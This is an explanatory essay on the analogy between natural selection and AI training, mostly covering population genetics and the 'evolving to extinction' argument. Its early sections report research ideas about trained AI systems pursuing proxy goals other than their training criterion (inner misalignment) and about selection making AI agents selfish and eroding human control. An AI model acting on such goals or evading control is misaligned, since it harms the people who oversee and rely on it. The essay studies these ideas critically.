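# Natural selection as an analogy for AI training, and the argument that species can evolve to extinction

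## What do natural selection and AI training have in common?

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable variants leave different numbers of copies. In training, the process that produces modern artificial intelligence, a computer gradually adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program does well by some measure. People who worry about advanced AI have compared the two for over twenty years. In the best-known version of the comparison, humans evolved through selection for reproduction, yet they want other things and use contraception. The worry is that a company that trains an AI to score well on one thing may similarly get a system that wants another. Another idea from the same literature is that selection can favour traits that ruin the population carrying them, so that a species evolves to extinction. Judging either idea requires some understanding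 of how selection and training work.

### Natural selection

In 1978 the biologist Richard Lewontin summarized Darwin's theory in three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals within a species differ (variation), offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). Darwin used wolves as an example. Wolves with longer legs run faster, so they catch more prey, starve less often and raise more pups, which also have long legs.

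An invented example shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose 10 of 100 wolves have long legs, and each wolf breeds alone and has pups with the same leg length as its own. Long-legged wolves leave three surviving pups each, and the others leave two. The next generation has 30 long-legged wolves and 180 short-legged ones, so the long-legged share rises from 10% to just over 14%. It reaches 20% one generation later and about 86% after ten generations. (Hunger and disease would limit the total in practice, but only the shares matter here.) The share rises even though no wolf changes from short-legged to long-legged and nobody wants longer-legged wolves. If leg length depended only on how well a pup ate, and parents did not pass it on, the share would stay at 10%.

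Lewontin's principles are good enough for most purposes, but they do not cover every case. For example, a variant that leaves the same number of offspring in half the time will also spread.

Real wolves have two parents, and parents pass on genes, not legs. An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene at a given place in the genome, and a wolf carries two copies at each such place, one from each parent. Suppose allele $A$ lengthens the legs and allele $a$ does not. Let $p$ be the share of $A$ among all the copies in the population, and $q = 1 - p$ the share of $a$. Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring a variant leaves, usually compared with its rivals. Write $w_D$ for the fitness of wolves with two copies of $A$, $w_H$ for those with one of each, and $w_R$ for those with two copies of $a$. If the wolves mate at random, the share of $A$ in the next generation is

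$$p' = \frac{w_D p^2 + w_H pq}{w_D p^2 + 2 w_H pq + w_R q^2}$$

The denominator is the average fitness of the population, and the numerator is the part of that average due to copies of $A$. With $p = 0.1$ and fitnesses of 1.5, 1.25 and 1, the formula gives $p' \approx 0.121$. As long as $w_D > w_H > w_R$, allele $A$ keeps spreading. If the wolves with one copy of each allele have the highest fitness, both alleles persist.

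Now halve all three fitnesses. The halves cancel, and $p'$ comes out the same. An allele's rise depends on how its carriers do against their rivals, and the formula is identical for a thriving population and a dying one. (The Price equation, a more general piece of bookkeeping, covers traits of any kind.)

A gene can also spread by helping its carrier's relatives reproduce. Yudkowsky (2007), in *An Alien God*, describes a gene that makes an animal sacrifice one unit of resources so that its brother gains three. The brother has a one-half chance of having inherited the same allele, so the allele gains an average of one and a half units for each unit sacrificed. Inclusive genetic fitness counts an organism's own reproduction plus its effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is measured over the genes that vary within a population. Chimpanzees and humans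 share about 95% of their genes, as Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), but a person's sister is still a closer relative than a chimpanzee, with a relatedness of one half.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them or more. Text is converted to numbers, the network calculates new numbers from them, and a computer converts the results back into text. Engineers choose the structure of the calculation, the data and the measure of success, but they do not set the parameters by hand. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how people specify an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm searches for parameters that do well on the objective.

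The usual objective is to make a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are, as small as possible. The usual algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. A network with a single parameter $\theta$ is enough to see it working. Let the network multiply its input by $\theta$, and suppose that for the input 2 the right answer is 6. Take the squared error as the loss, $L = (2\theta - 6)^2$. Each step is

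$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \frac{dL}{d\theta}$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Start at $\theta = 1$. The output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is $-16$, so with $\eta = 0.05$ the parameter moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes it to 2.28, with a loss of about 2.07, and further steps close in on 3, the right value. A real network does the same with all its parameters at once.

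A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. After enough training steps on enough text, the model writes fluent prose, although nobody programmed in any rules of grammar.

Reinforcement learning is used when there is no single right answer to compare with, which is often the case. The system does something (writes a reply, makes a move in a game, runs a command), and a scoring procedure returns a number, the reward. Training then changes the parameters to make whatever preceded a high reward more probable. The score may come from human raters, from a second network that predicts what raters would think, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The word "reward" is a little misleading, since it suggests a treat. The number is used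 to calculate the parameter changes, and the method doesn't require the network to receive or represent it.

Developers of chat assistants generally train a model on prediction first and then use reinforcement learning. During the second stage, they often penalize the model for drifting too far from the one that prediction produced. This penalty matters to the optimistic character in Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024).

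### What the two processes share

Natural selection and AI training both have a selection criterion, which is whatever determines which variants persist or grow stronger. The criterion is reproduction in nature and loss or reward in training. Each process, repeated many times, produces things that do remarkably well by its criterion.

Natural selection and gradient descent both lack foresight. Yudkowsky's example is the human eye, in which the light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves that serve them, leaving a blind spot where the nerves pass through the retina. An engineer would turn the retina around, but selection could not, because no single mutation both reverses the cells and reroutes the nerves, and an animal halfway through the redesign would be blind. Gradient descent is similarly local, since each step is based on the slope of the loss at the current parameters, with no plan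 for what the network should look like a million steps later.

The other common feature is that nobody specified the inner workings of the product. Biologists have to dissect a brain to find out how it works, and researchers have to do something similar with a trained network. The pessimist in Davis's dialogue argues that gradient descent does all the detailed engineering, so the makers don't understand the result. His opponent answers that engineers do understand a good deal, such as why very deep networks train better when some connections skip layers. Both have a point, because engineers can know why a training method succeeds without knowing what the finished network computes.

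The analogy is also loose in other ways. Natural selection needs a population whose members reproduce and die, while gradient descent usually adjusts a single network. Gradient descent also calculates the direction of each change, whereas mutations are random. How much these differences matter depends on what someone is using the analogy to prove.

### Three claims that people run together

Writers on AI take at least three separate lessons from evolution, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

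One lesson is that the products of selection need not value the selection criterion. Humans are the standard example. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* describes how selection gave animal brains reward signals for things like fatty food and sex, which correlated with reproduction in ancestral conditions. People now seek those things whether or not any children result. Such things are called proxies, because they correlated with the selection criterion during selection and the product pursues them in its place. The corresponding worry about AI is inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues a goal other than its training criterion. This differs from the more familiar problem of choosing a bad criterion and getting exactly what one asked for. The lesson doesn't apply to products that aren't trying to achieve anything, such as plants, an example from Hubinger and colleagues.

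Selection need not benefit the population, or anyone. In *Evolving to Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a gene whose carrier sacrifices itself to save its entire species from a disaster. All the carriers of the rival allele survive without making any sacrifice, so the gene for self-sacrifice becomes rarer. If disasters keep coming, the gene disappears, and the species soon follows. The argument doesn't depend on minds or goals, so it would apply even to grass. Here the harm comes from the selection criterion operating as usual, whereas the worry about proxies is that the product of selection or training will stop following the criterion.

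The remaining claim, that AI systems may themselves come under selection, is less of an analogy than the others. If AI systems vary, if new ones inherit features from old ones, and if some get copied more than others, then Lewontin's principles apply to them directly. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in lecture slides that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it will give future AI agents selfish tendencies, which will erode human control. Hendrycks (2024) treats some misalignment as inevitable for this reason. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich do not find the argument compelling as it stands. They point out in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, so it matters which kind AI development turns out to be. This selection takes place among finished systems, through the choices of customers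 and companies or through the systems' own copying, whereas training takes place inside each system.

Any of these can be true without the others. Animals that cared only about spreading their genes would be a counterexample to the lesson about proxies, but they could still evolve to extinction, because each would gain by outbreeding its neighbours even though this harmed them all. Humans care little about gene frequencies, yet they number more than eight billion. And a company might train a model whose goal was exactly what its reward measured, then lose customers to a less scrupulous model.

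The first and last claims are in some tension. Contraception is evidence that strong selection can fail to make creatures care at all about what it selects for, while the argument about selfish AI depends on selection being good at shaping behaviour. The two are compatible, since a creature can behave selfishly without caring about its genes, but citing contraception as proof that AI systems will evolve to be selfish leaves out several steps in the argument.

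### How the comparison entered discussion of AI

The idea predates the texts that made it famous. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai asked on SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology, why humans are not "faithful servants of our genes", and whether people hoping to build a friendly superhuman intelligence could learn something from the genes' failure. Dai attributed much of that failure to ideas that spread faster than genetic defences against them could evolve, whereas most people now explain it differently. Dai republished the message in January 2026 as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* and recalled that it had gone mostly unnoticed.

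In November 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about how to make a superintelligence safe, published several posts on evolution, including *An Alien God*, *Thou Art Godshatter* and *Evolving to Extinction*. *Evolving to Extinction* does not discuss AI, but Yudkowsky discussed it a few days later in *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*. He described brains as a general intelligence that took natural selection 3.85 billion years to produce, and warned against letting such a process run at full power.

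The series had a narrower purpose than its later reputation suggests. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, from December 2007, Yudkowsky explained that the posts were groundwork for answering people who thought they had found one simple goal to program into a superintelligence. Evolution was a real example of a simple criterion whose consequences people keep getting wrong. It also explained why human values are so many and varied. The series led up to *Fake Utility Functions*, which ends with a note that its readers were not yet ready to discuss "Friendly AI, as such".

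In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues brought the comparison into machine learning and introduced a vocabulary for trained systems that have goals of their own. They were cautious about how much the comparison could show, and called it "an evocative analogy" in a footnote. By 2024 it was familiar enough that Davis named a dialogue after it, in which one character complains of having heard it for fifteen years. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented it to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The dispute continued in January 2026, when a LessWrong contributor writing as peralice argued in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* that the argument's flaws are irreparable, while agreeing to some extent with the points people use it to make.

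## What does natural selection increase, if not the good of the species?

The long-legged wolves spread because they left more pups than other wolves did, and it made no difference whether wolves in general were thriving. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, describes how many biologists of the early twentieth century explained traits by the good of the species, assuming that whatever helps an individual also helps its group and eventually its species. The mathematics needed to check this assumption is short, and much of it comes from George Price, a chemist who later took up evolutionary theory.

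### The Price equation

The average of any numerical trait, such as leg length, can change in a population for two reasons. Individuals with some values may leave more offspring than others (selection), and offspring may differ from their parents (transmission). Price's 1970 equation separates these two effects.

Let parent $i$ make up a share $q_i$ of the population and have the trait value $z_i$. Its offspring make up a share $q_i'$ of the next generation, so its relative fitness is $w_i = q_i'/q_i$, which averages 1 over the population. Write $\Delta z_i$ for the average difference between its offspring's value and its own. The new average of the trait is $\sum q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i)$. Subtracting the old average, $\sum q_i z_i$, gives

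$$\Delta \bar z = \left(\sum_i q_i w_i z_i - \sum_i q_i z_i\right) + \sum_i q_i w_i\,\Delta z_i$$

Since $w$ averages 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of fitness and the trait, a statistic that is positive when high values of one go with high values of the other. The last sum is an average over parents, so the equation becomes

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

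The first term is selection and the second is transmission. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) derives the same split from the product rule of calculus. An average is a sum of shares times values, so it can change through either the shares or the values.

The wolf example illustrates both terms. Give long-legged wolves the value 1 and short-legged ones 0, so that the average is the share of wolves with long legs. With the same numbers as before (ten long-legged wolves in 100, leaving three pups each to the others' two), the average wolf leaves 2.1 pups. The relative fitness of a long-legged wolf is $3/2.1 \approx 1.43$, and the covariance, which is the selection term, is $0.1 \times 1.43 - 0.1 \approx 0.043$. If pups inherit their parents' leg length exactly, the transmission term is zero and the share rises from 10% to 14.3%. Now suppose leg length depends only on food, and one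 pup in ten grows long legs regardless of its parents. The selection term is still 0.043, because long-legged wolves still leave more pups, but the transmission term is now $-0.043$, so the share stays at 10%.

Nothing in the derivation is specific to genes or even to living things, and some theorists criticize the equation for this. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner agrees that the equation can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies the fitnesses, but answers that a child learning football does need to be told what winning is. On this view, the equation is useful as a definition of selection. It defines selection as increasing whatever is associated with leaving more offspring than others do.

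### Fisher's theorem

The trait in the equation can be fitness itself. Let $f$ be the actual number of offspring and $\bar f$ its average, so that $w = f/\bar f$. If there is no mutation, and each type's fitness stays constant, the transmission term disappears and

$$\Delta \bar f = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f}, f\right) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\bar f}$$

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called a version of this result the fundamental theorem of natural selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives it in this form before modelling evolution among AI systems. A variance is never negative, so average fitness rises until everyone is equally fit. Among the wolves the variance is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and the average number of pups rises from 2.1 to about 2.14.

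Selection can therefore improve a population by this measure, but only under demanding conditions. Most mutations that affect fitness lower it, so with mutation the second term is usually negative and counteracts the first. A type with very high fitness can even lose to a less fit one if its mutant offspring do badly and its rival's mutants do nearly as well as their parents. Harris calls this "survival of the flattest" and cites experiments with viruses that support it. The assumption that fitnesses stay constant is a bigger problem.

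### When fitness depends on the neighbours

Selection is frequency-dependent when a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Imagine a population in which a share $p$ of individuals cooperate and the rest, the defectors, do not. Everyone benefits from living among cooperators, but cooperating has a cost. Cooperators have fitness $1 + 2p$ and defectors $1.5 + 2p$. Defectors are therefore ahead by 0.5 whatever the value of $p$, and their share always grows. The average fitness is

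$$\bar f = p(1 + 2p) + (1-p)(1.5 + 2p) = 1.5 + 1.5p$$

which is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1.5 when nobody does. If 90% cooperate at first, average fitness is 2.85. After ten generations about 60% still cooperate and the average is 2.41, and after twenty the figures are 10% and 1.65. Selection favours the fitter type in every generation and cuts average fitness almost in half. (The population still grows, since 1.5 is more than 1. Whether selection can take a population below replacement is a further matter.)

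Fisher's formula still holds in this example. In the first generation $\operatorname{Var}(f)/\bar f$ is about 0.008, and the increase in the fitter type raises average fitness by that much. But having fewer cooperators also lowers everyone's fitness by about 0.032, for a net loss of 0.024. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, explains that Fisher meant the theorem to cover only the gain, and attributed the rest of the change to "deterioration of the environment". Biologists nevertheless read it as a claim about the total change. They accepted it uncritically for decades, then dropped it in the 1960s when simple models showed average fitness falling. In 1972 Price showed that the theorem was correct as Fisher had intended it, though Price was disappointed by its limited scope.

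The word "environment" can mislead here, because the evolving population itself causes the deterioration. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, suspect that Fisher wasn't thinking of this kind of feedback. Gardner considers the theorem's narrowness its strength, because the theorem identifies the part of the change that produces adaptations. Predicting the cooperators' future from what would be best for the population would get the direction of change wrong.

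### Sons and daughters

The balance of the sexes is a real example of this. One male can father the young of many females, so most species could manage with far fewer males. Yudkowsky compares two imaginary groups in which every mother has four children: two sons and two daughters in the first group, and one son and three daughters in the second. Both groups have the same number of children, but the second has 50% more mothers in the next generation. It therefore has 50% more grandchildren and, since $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, 125% more great-grandchildren.

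Fisher's argument explains why the second group cannot keep its advantage. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. With three females to every male, a daughter has four children and a son has twelve on average. An ordinary mother in this group has three daughters and one son, which gives her $3 \times 4 + 12 = 24$ grandchildren. A mother with a mutation that gives her four sons has 48. The mutation spreads, males become more common, and each male fathers fewer children. The advantage disappears once there are as many males as females, because every mother then has 16 grandchildren whatever her mix of sons and daughters.

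Selection equalizes the total resources parents invest in each sex. If a son took half as many resources to raise as a daughter, sons would be twice as numerous at equilibrium. Balanced numbers are nonetheless common, even in species where the male leaves straight after mating. Yudkowsky takes the even numbers in maternity wards as a sign that, in humans, selection among individuals overwhelms any selection among groups. That is reasonable if hunter-gatherers needed about the same resources to raise boys and girls, which Yudkowsky finds plausible but doesn't establish. Some other species produce mostly daughters. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight 2005) counts explaining these ratios among the successes of the historically controversial idea that selection also acts on groups.

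### The dispute over group selection

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding for the benefit of their group. Most animal populations could exhaust their food supply, but most don't. Wynne-Edwards thought that territories, dominance hierarchies and mass displays (which let animals gauge their numbers) kept breeding in check. Groups without such restraint would run out of food and die out, leaving the restrained groups.

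Critics quickly found two weaknesses in the idea that animals limit their breeding for the good of the group, and *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) explains both for students. An individual that breeds freely in a restrained group leaves more offspring than its neighbours, so restraint disappears from the group. Individuals also reproduce much faster than groups die out, so free breeders have many generations to take over a group before it goes extinct.

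George C. Williams made the case at length in the 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, and added the rule that biologists should assume the simplest form of natural selection unless the evidence clearly shows that it isn't enough. The simplest form can explain much apparent restraint. For instance, a bird that lays fewer eggs may raise more chicks. But Goodnight points out that the rule limits what biologists can find. If selection among groups and selection among individuals act in the same direction, a biologist following Williams attributes the whole effect to selection among individuals, so group selection comes up only as an explanation of self-sacrifice.

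John Maynard Smith had offered a mathematical version in 1964, using imaginary mice that live in haystacks. Mated females start separate colonies, which grow for several generations before all the mice leave, mix and mate. "Timid" mice eat sparingly and "aggressive" mice do not. Timid colonies do better, but Maynard Smith assumed that the aggressive allele takes over completely in any haystack it enters. Timidity then survives only if colonies hardly ever interbreed. Wynne-Edwards objected to the assumptions, with some justice, since they made it impossible for the timid allele to persist in a mixed haystack. In the 1970s other theorists built models in which groups break up earlier, and selfishness did not always prevail. By then most biologists had dismissed group selection.

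Price's equation is useful here as well, because the covariance splits into a part between groups and a part within them:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w, z) = \operatorname{Cov}_{\text{between}}(W, Z) + \operatorname{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{within}}(w, z)\right]$$

where $W$ and $Z$ are a group's average fitness and average trait. Put the cooperators and defectors from before into two groups of 100, one with 90 cooperators and one with 10, and let fitness depend on the share of cooperators in an individual's own group. After one generation cooperators have lost ground in both groups, falling from 90% to 88.4% and from 10% to 7.3%. Yet their share of the whole population has risen from 50% to 58.7%, because the first group has left 285 offspring and the second only 165. The between-group part of the change is $+10.7$ percentage points and the within-group part is $-2$.

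The gain doesn't last by itself. If the groups stay separate, defectors eventually take over each of them. If everyone mixes and forms large new groups at random, the groups are nearly identical, so selection between groups has almost nothing to act on. Cooperation keeps spreading only if cooperators keep ending up in the same groups.

Living among relatives is one way for that to happen. Gardner therefore regards kin selection (the spread of genes that help relatives) and group selection as two descriptions of the same process, and the decades of argument between their supporters as "largely over nothing". Van Veelen and colleagues deny that the two are equivalent. Even if Gardner is right, the equation alone cannot show how large either part is in nature, and Wynne-Edwards's critics had made a claim about those sizes.

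### Selection on groups in the laboratory

Michael Wade ran the first experiments on group selection in the 1970s, with the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Wade kept many small populations and chose whole populations to found the next set, the most populous in one treatment and the least populous in another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, groups averaged 178 beetles in the first treatment and 20 in the second. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, Wade had formed the groups at random, without putting relatives together, and selection on individuals did not produce the same effect.

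The response was far larger than the models had predicted, and Goodnight gives two likely reasons. Most models assumed that the offspring of all the surviving groups were mixed before new groups formed, whereas Wade kept each group's offspring together, so differences between lines of groups could build up over the rounds. The models also assumed that each gene has a fixed effect that adds to the others. But the size of a beetle population depends partly on how its members affect one another, and selecting the best individuals does little to improve that.

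Goodnight's own experiments support the second point. In one, Goodnight grew thale cress in populations of 16 plants and bred the next generation from the three populations out of nine with the largest (or smallest) average leaf area. Leaf area responded to this selection among populations, but not to selection among individual plants. In another, Goodnight selected whole communities of two beetle species for population size or for the rate at which beetles left. Both traits responded, but the differences vanished when each species lived alone. When the selected beetles lived with partners from an unselected strain, the differences in leaving rate returned, but the differences in population size did not. Selection for population size had therefore apparently acted on how the two evolving species affected each other.

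Selection among groups has also been useful in poultry breeding. When William Muir selected laying hens by the performance of their whole cage, with nine birds from one father in each cage, mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

Goodnight lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection up to 2000, all of which found a significant response. A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that group selection matters much in nature, because an experimenter who picks whole groups and decides who may found the next ones creates conditions that Williams doubted were common in the wild. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists these conditions: small groups, close relationships within them, little migration, and no survivors from failed groups joining others.

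House mice may be a natural example. A male with one copy of the t-allele passes it to 85–95% of his sperm instead of half, and a male with two copies is sterile. Richard Lewontin calculated that the allele should settle at a frequency of about 0.70, but the observed figure was 0.36. Sinervo attributes the gap to mice living in small groups with about two breeding males. If both are sterile, the group dies out, along with its t-alleles. This explanation fits, but the gap could also come from some unnoticed disadvantage to mice with a single copy.

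Biologists now mostly accept that selection between groups can promote cooperation, according to *Ecology and multilevel selection explain aggression in spider colonies* (2016), but disagree about whether selection within groups undoes that cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that disputes over the "unit of selection" have often mixed up several questions. Gardner has worked out when a group should evolve as if it were a single organism. Fisher's theorem applies to the fitness of groups only if there is no selection within them. The Portuguese man-of-war, a floating colony of genetically identical animals, comes close to meeting this condition, but herds and flocks do not, and a whole species is even further from meeting it.

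### Does evolution maximize anything?

Natural selection does not in general maximize average fitness, as the cooperators show. Gardner instead proposes inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's help to relatives as well as its own reproduction. Inclusive fitness covers only the effects of the individual's own actions, so a version of Fisher's theorem that uses it shows what organisms should look designed to achieve. Gardner doesn't claim that they achieve it, and cites William Paley, who argued for a divine designer and noted that even a broken watch's intricate design shows its purpose. The practical argument for this approach is that biologists who work out what an optimal animal would do often get useful predictions, and when a prediction fails badly, they have usually overlooked something about the animal.

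Dieckmann and Ferrière are much less willing to say that evolution maximizes anything. Evolution can steadily increase some quantity only if the better of two variants stays better whoever else is in the population, and they argue that this is the exception in realistic models. Males of the side-blotched lizard have three ways of getting mates: holding a territory, guarding a female, or sneaking matings. Territorial males do best where most males are guards, guards do best where most are sneakers, and sneakers do best where most are territorial. The population can therefore cycle through the three strategies, and no quantity can rise at every step of a cycle. Even where evolution does maximize something, that quantity need not help the population last. Defectors do better than cooperators whatever the mix of the two, so evolution consistently moves towards defection, which gives the lowest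 possible average fitness.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Gardner's claim is about what an individual appears designed to do given the current population, while Dieckmann and Ferrière ask whether a single scale that applies in every population can predict the outcome of evolution. Often the best available prediction is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can beat once everyone has adopted it. Equal investment in sons and daughters is such a strategy. When other mothers follow it, a mother cannot do better by changing her mix, but in the group with three daughters to every son she would do best to have only sons.

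## How does the “evolving to extinction” argument work?

*Evolving to Extinction* opens with the sex ratio, where a mother's interest conflicts with her group's. Yudkowsky then makes the much stronger claim that an allele can destroy a species by spreading to every member. The post is short and full of jokes, and it relies heavily on its examples. Some of these are good genetics, but others are guesses, and one is about the wrong animal.

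### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky doesn't number any premises, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An allele becomes more common when its carriers leave more copies of it than the carriers of rival alleles leave of theirs.
2. Only the difference between rivals matters. An allele can gain just as easily in a shrinking population as in a growing one.
3. Some alleles gain on their rivals in a way that harms the whole population, and they keep gaining however severe the harm becomes.
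4. Such an allele can therefore spread to every member, and the species dies out.

The first two steps are standard population genetics. Halving the fitness of every wolf, for example, didn't change the alleles' shares. The third step doesn't follow from them. The defectors in the earlier example did a lot of damage, but their population still grew. Extinction requires an allele that pushes the population's reproduction below replacement and keeps its advantage over rival alleles until the population dies out. Whether such alleles exist is an empirical question, so the argument needs at least one good example.

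One good example would show only that species can evolve to extinction. Yudkowsky also supposes that a "probably-large number" of vanished species did, but the four steps don't support any estimate of how many.

Yudkowsky applies the phrase "evolve to extinction" to three different events. Selection may directly cause a population to collapse. It may remove a safeguard, so that the species dies out in a later disaster it would otherwise have survived. Or it may act among the cells of one body and kill that body, while the species survives. The first event differs from the second in that it would happen even if the outside world never changed.

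### A chromosome that produces only sons

The best example of direct collapse is a segregation distorter, a gene that passes to more than half of a parent's offspring. In mammals, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y. Each sperm carries either an X, which produces a daughter, or a Y, which produces a son. Suppose a mutation on the Y chromosome disables all the sperm that carry an X. A male with this driving Y fathers only sons, and they all inherit it.

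*Selfish genetic elements*, a review of genes that spread at their carriers' expense, credits the geneticist Sergey Gershenson with noticing in 1928 that such genes could wipe out a species. Hamilton analyzed the case of a driving Y chromosome in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967). The usual argument for equal numbers of sons and daughters is based on the grandchildren a parent has through both. But a Y chromosome passes only to sons, so daughters don't help it spread.

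Let $p$ be the share of males that carry the driving Y, and let every female mate once with a random male and have $c$ surviving children. Carriers father $c$ sons per mating, and ordinary males father $c/2$ sons and $c/2$ daughters. The odds that a male in the next generation is a carrier are

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{cp}{c(1-p)/2} = 2 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds that a male carries the driving Y double every generation. If 1% of males carry it at first, the odds are 1 to 99. After seven generations they are 128 to 99, so 56% of males carry it, and after ten generations 91% do.

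Only ordinary males have daughters, so the number of females changes from $F$ to

$$F' = F \times \frac{c(1-p)}{2}$$

With four surviving children per mother, this is $2F(1-p)$, and the number of females shrinks once more than half the males are carriers. The table starts with 1,000 of each sex and assumes there is always enough food.

| Generation | Share of males carrying the driving Y | Males | Females |
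|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 14% | 16,000 | 13,800 |
| 7 | 56% | 100,000 | 43,600 |
| 10 | 91% | 78,000 | 6,900 |
| 12 | 98% | 4,700 | 110 |
| 14 | 99% | 21 | fewer than 1 |

The population looks healthy for seven generations, apart from a growing surplus of males, but seven generations later it is extinct. Because the odds keep doubling, the decline would begin only a generation or two later if each mother had eight surviving children instead of four.

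Hamilton assumed two children per mother, which keeps an ordinary population steady, and began with one carrier among 1,000 males. The expected number of females drops below one in the fifteenth generation. Most of that decline comes late. On these assumptions, about 78% of the females remain after eight generations.

The result depends on the driving Y being very effective. If a quarter of a carrier's children were daughters, a population with four surviving children per mother could hold steady even after every male carried the driving Y. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, which models a driving X, also finds that complete drive leads to extinction and that a population can survive weaker drive.

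Several readers disputed this example in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. One argued that the females do very well, since each of them finds a mate while most males die childless. That is true (by generation 12 there are 42 males to every female), but the driving Y still spreads because it competes with the ordinary Y. All males have the same poor chance of mating, and a carrier who mates has twice as many sons as an ordinary male who mates.

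A better objection was that scarce females make daughters valuable, so genes for having daughters should spread and restore the balance. Hamilton had already partly agreed that a mutation on another chromosome that disables the driving Y would spread, for the same reason that genes for having sons spread when males are scarce, and that it could save the population. The mutation would only slow the driving Y's spread, not stop it, but the Y would no longer do damage. Another commenter replied that such a mutation might not arise in time. This is a serious problem when the population has about fourteen generations left, unless a few animals already carry the mutation. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect many populations to survive, but it doesn't rule out extinction.

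### The wrong mouse

Yudkowsky presents the all-male chromosome as real, citing "the male sex chromosome of some mice". House mice do have a well-known segregation distorter, the t-haplotype (called the t-allele in the earlier discussion of group selection), but it isn't on a sex chromosome. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) places it on chromosome 17, which both males and females have in pairs. It gains its advantage by making sperm that lack it swim poorly. A male's daughters inherit it as readily as his sons do, so it doesn't produce all-male litters. Some variants kill any mouse with two copies, and at most about 30% of the mice in a population carry the t-haplotype.

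House mice also have a conflict between their sex chromosomes, but it is very different from Yudkowsky's description of a Y chromosome whose carriers father only sons. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* (Friocourt, Perrin and colleagues, 2023) describes two competing sets of genes, one on the X and one on the Y, with roughly 50 to 150 copies each. Males lacking some of the X's copies father more sons, and males lacking some of the Y's copies father more daughters. In wild populations, the two copy numbers rise and fall together, and a balance between them keeps the sex ratio even. A close relative, the African pygmy mouse, has a distorter on its sex chromosomes, but it also has three kinds of sex chromosome, and its distorter isn't a Y that produces only sons either.

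Yudkowsky most likely merged the t-haplotype with Hamilton's hypothetical Y chromosome. He also speculates in the post that group selection keeps the mouse gene rare, which biologists have suggested about the t-haplotype.

The mix-up also affects the conclusion. Yudkowsky imagines mice that evolve the ability to fly and migrate for the winter, forming one big breeding population in which the distorter spreads to every male and the species dies out. The t-haplotype would not spread to every male, because two copies of it are so harmful. Its frequency levelled off even in Lewontin's calculation, which left out the effect of small groups. Group selection may also explain less of the low frequency in real mice than Yudkowsky suggests. Friocourt and colleagues explain that the t-haplotype also does some damage to the sperm that carry it, so males with one copy do badly when a female mates with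 several males.

The example is easy to fix by using mosquitoes instead. According to *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae*, researchers have found driving Y chromosomes in two mosquito species, *Aedes aegypti* and *Culex pipiens*. Hamilton notes that the "Y" in *Aedes* is apparently a single male-determining gene, and that some strains have other genes that restrain it.

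Few driving Y chromosomes are known. *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans* reports that distorters are found more often on X chromosomes than on Y chromosomes. Hamilton expected this because he thought a species with a Y prone to such mutations would not last long. He may be right, but driving Ys would also be rare if the mutation seldom happened, so their rarity is weak evidence that they have caused many extinctions.

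One reader asked whether the flying mice were simply a case of group selection. Populations with the distorter die out, mice from elsewhere move in, and the allele stays rare in the world as a whole. Hamilton describes the same process in a population whose members mate only with their neighbours. The driving Y causes a local collapse, ordinary animals fill the space, and some kind of balance may follow. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's position. He denies that group selection builds complex adaptations for preserving a species, which would take many steps in the right direction, but removing one disastrous allele only requires the groups that have it to die. The reader's point still narrows the argument, because a driving Y threatens a whole species mainly when the species breeds as one population.

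### Viruses that kill too fast

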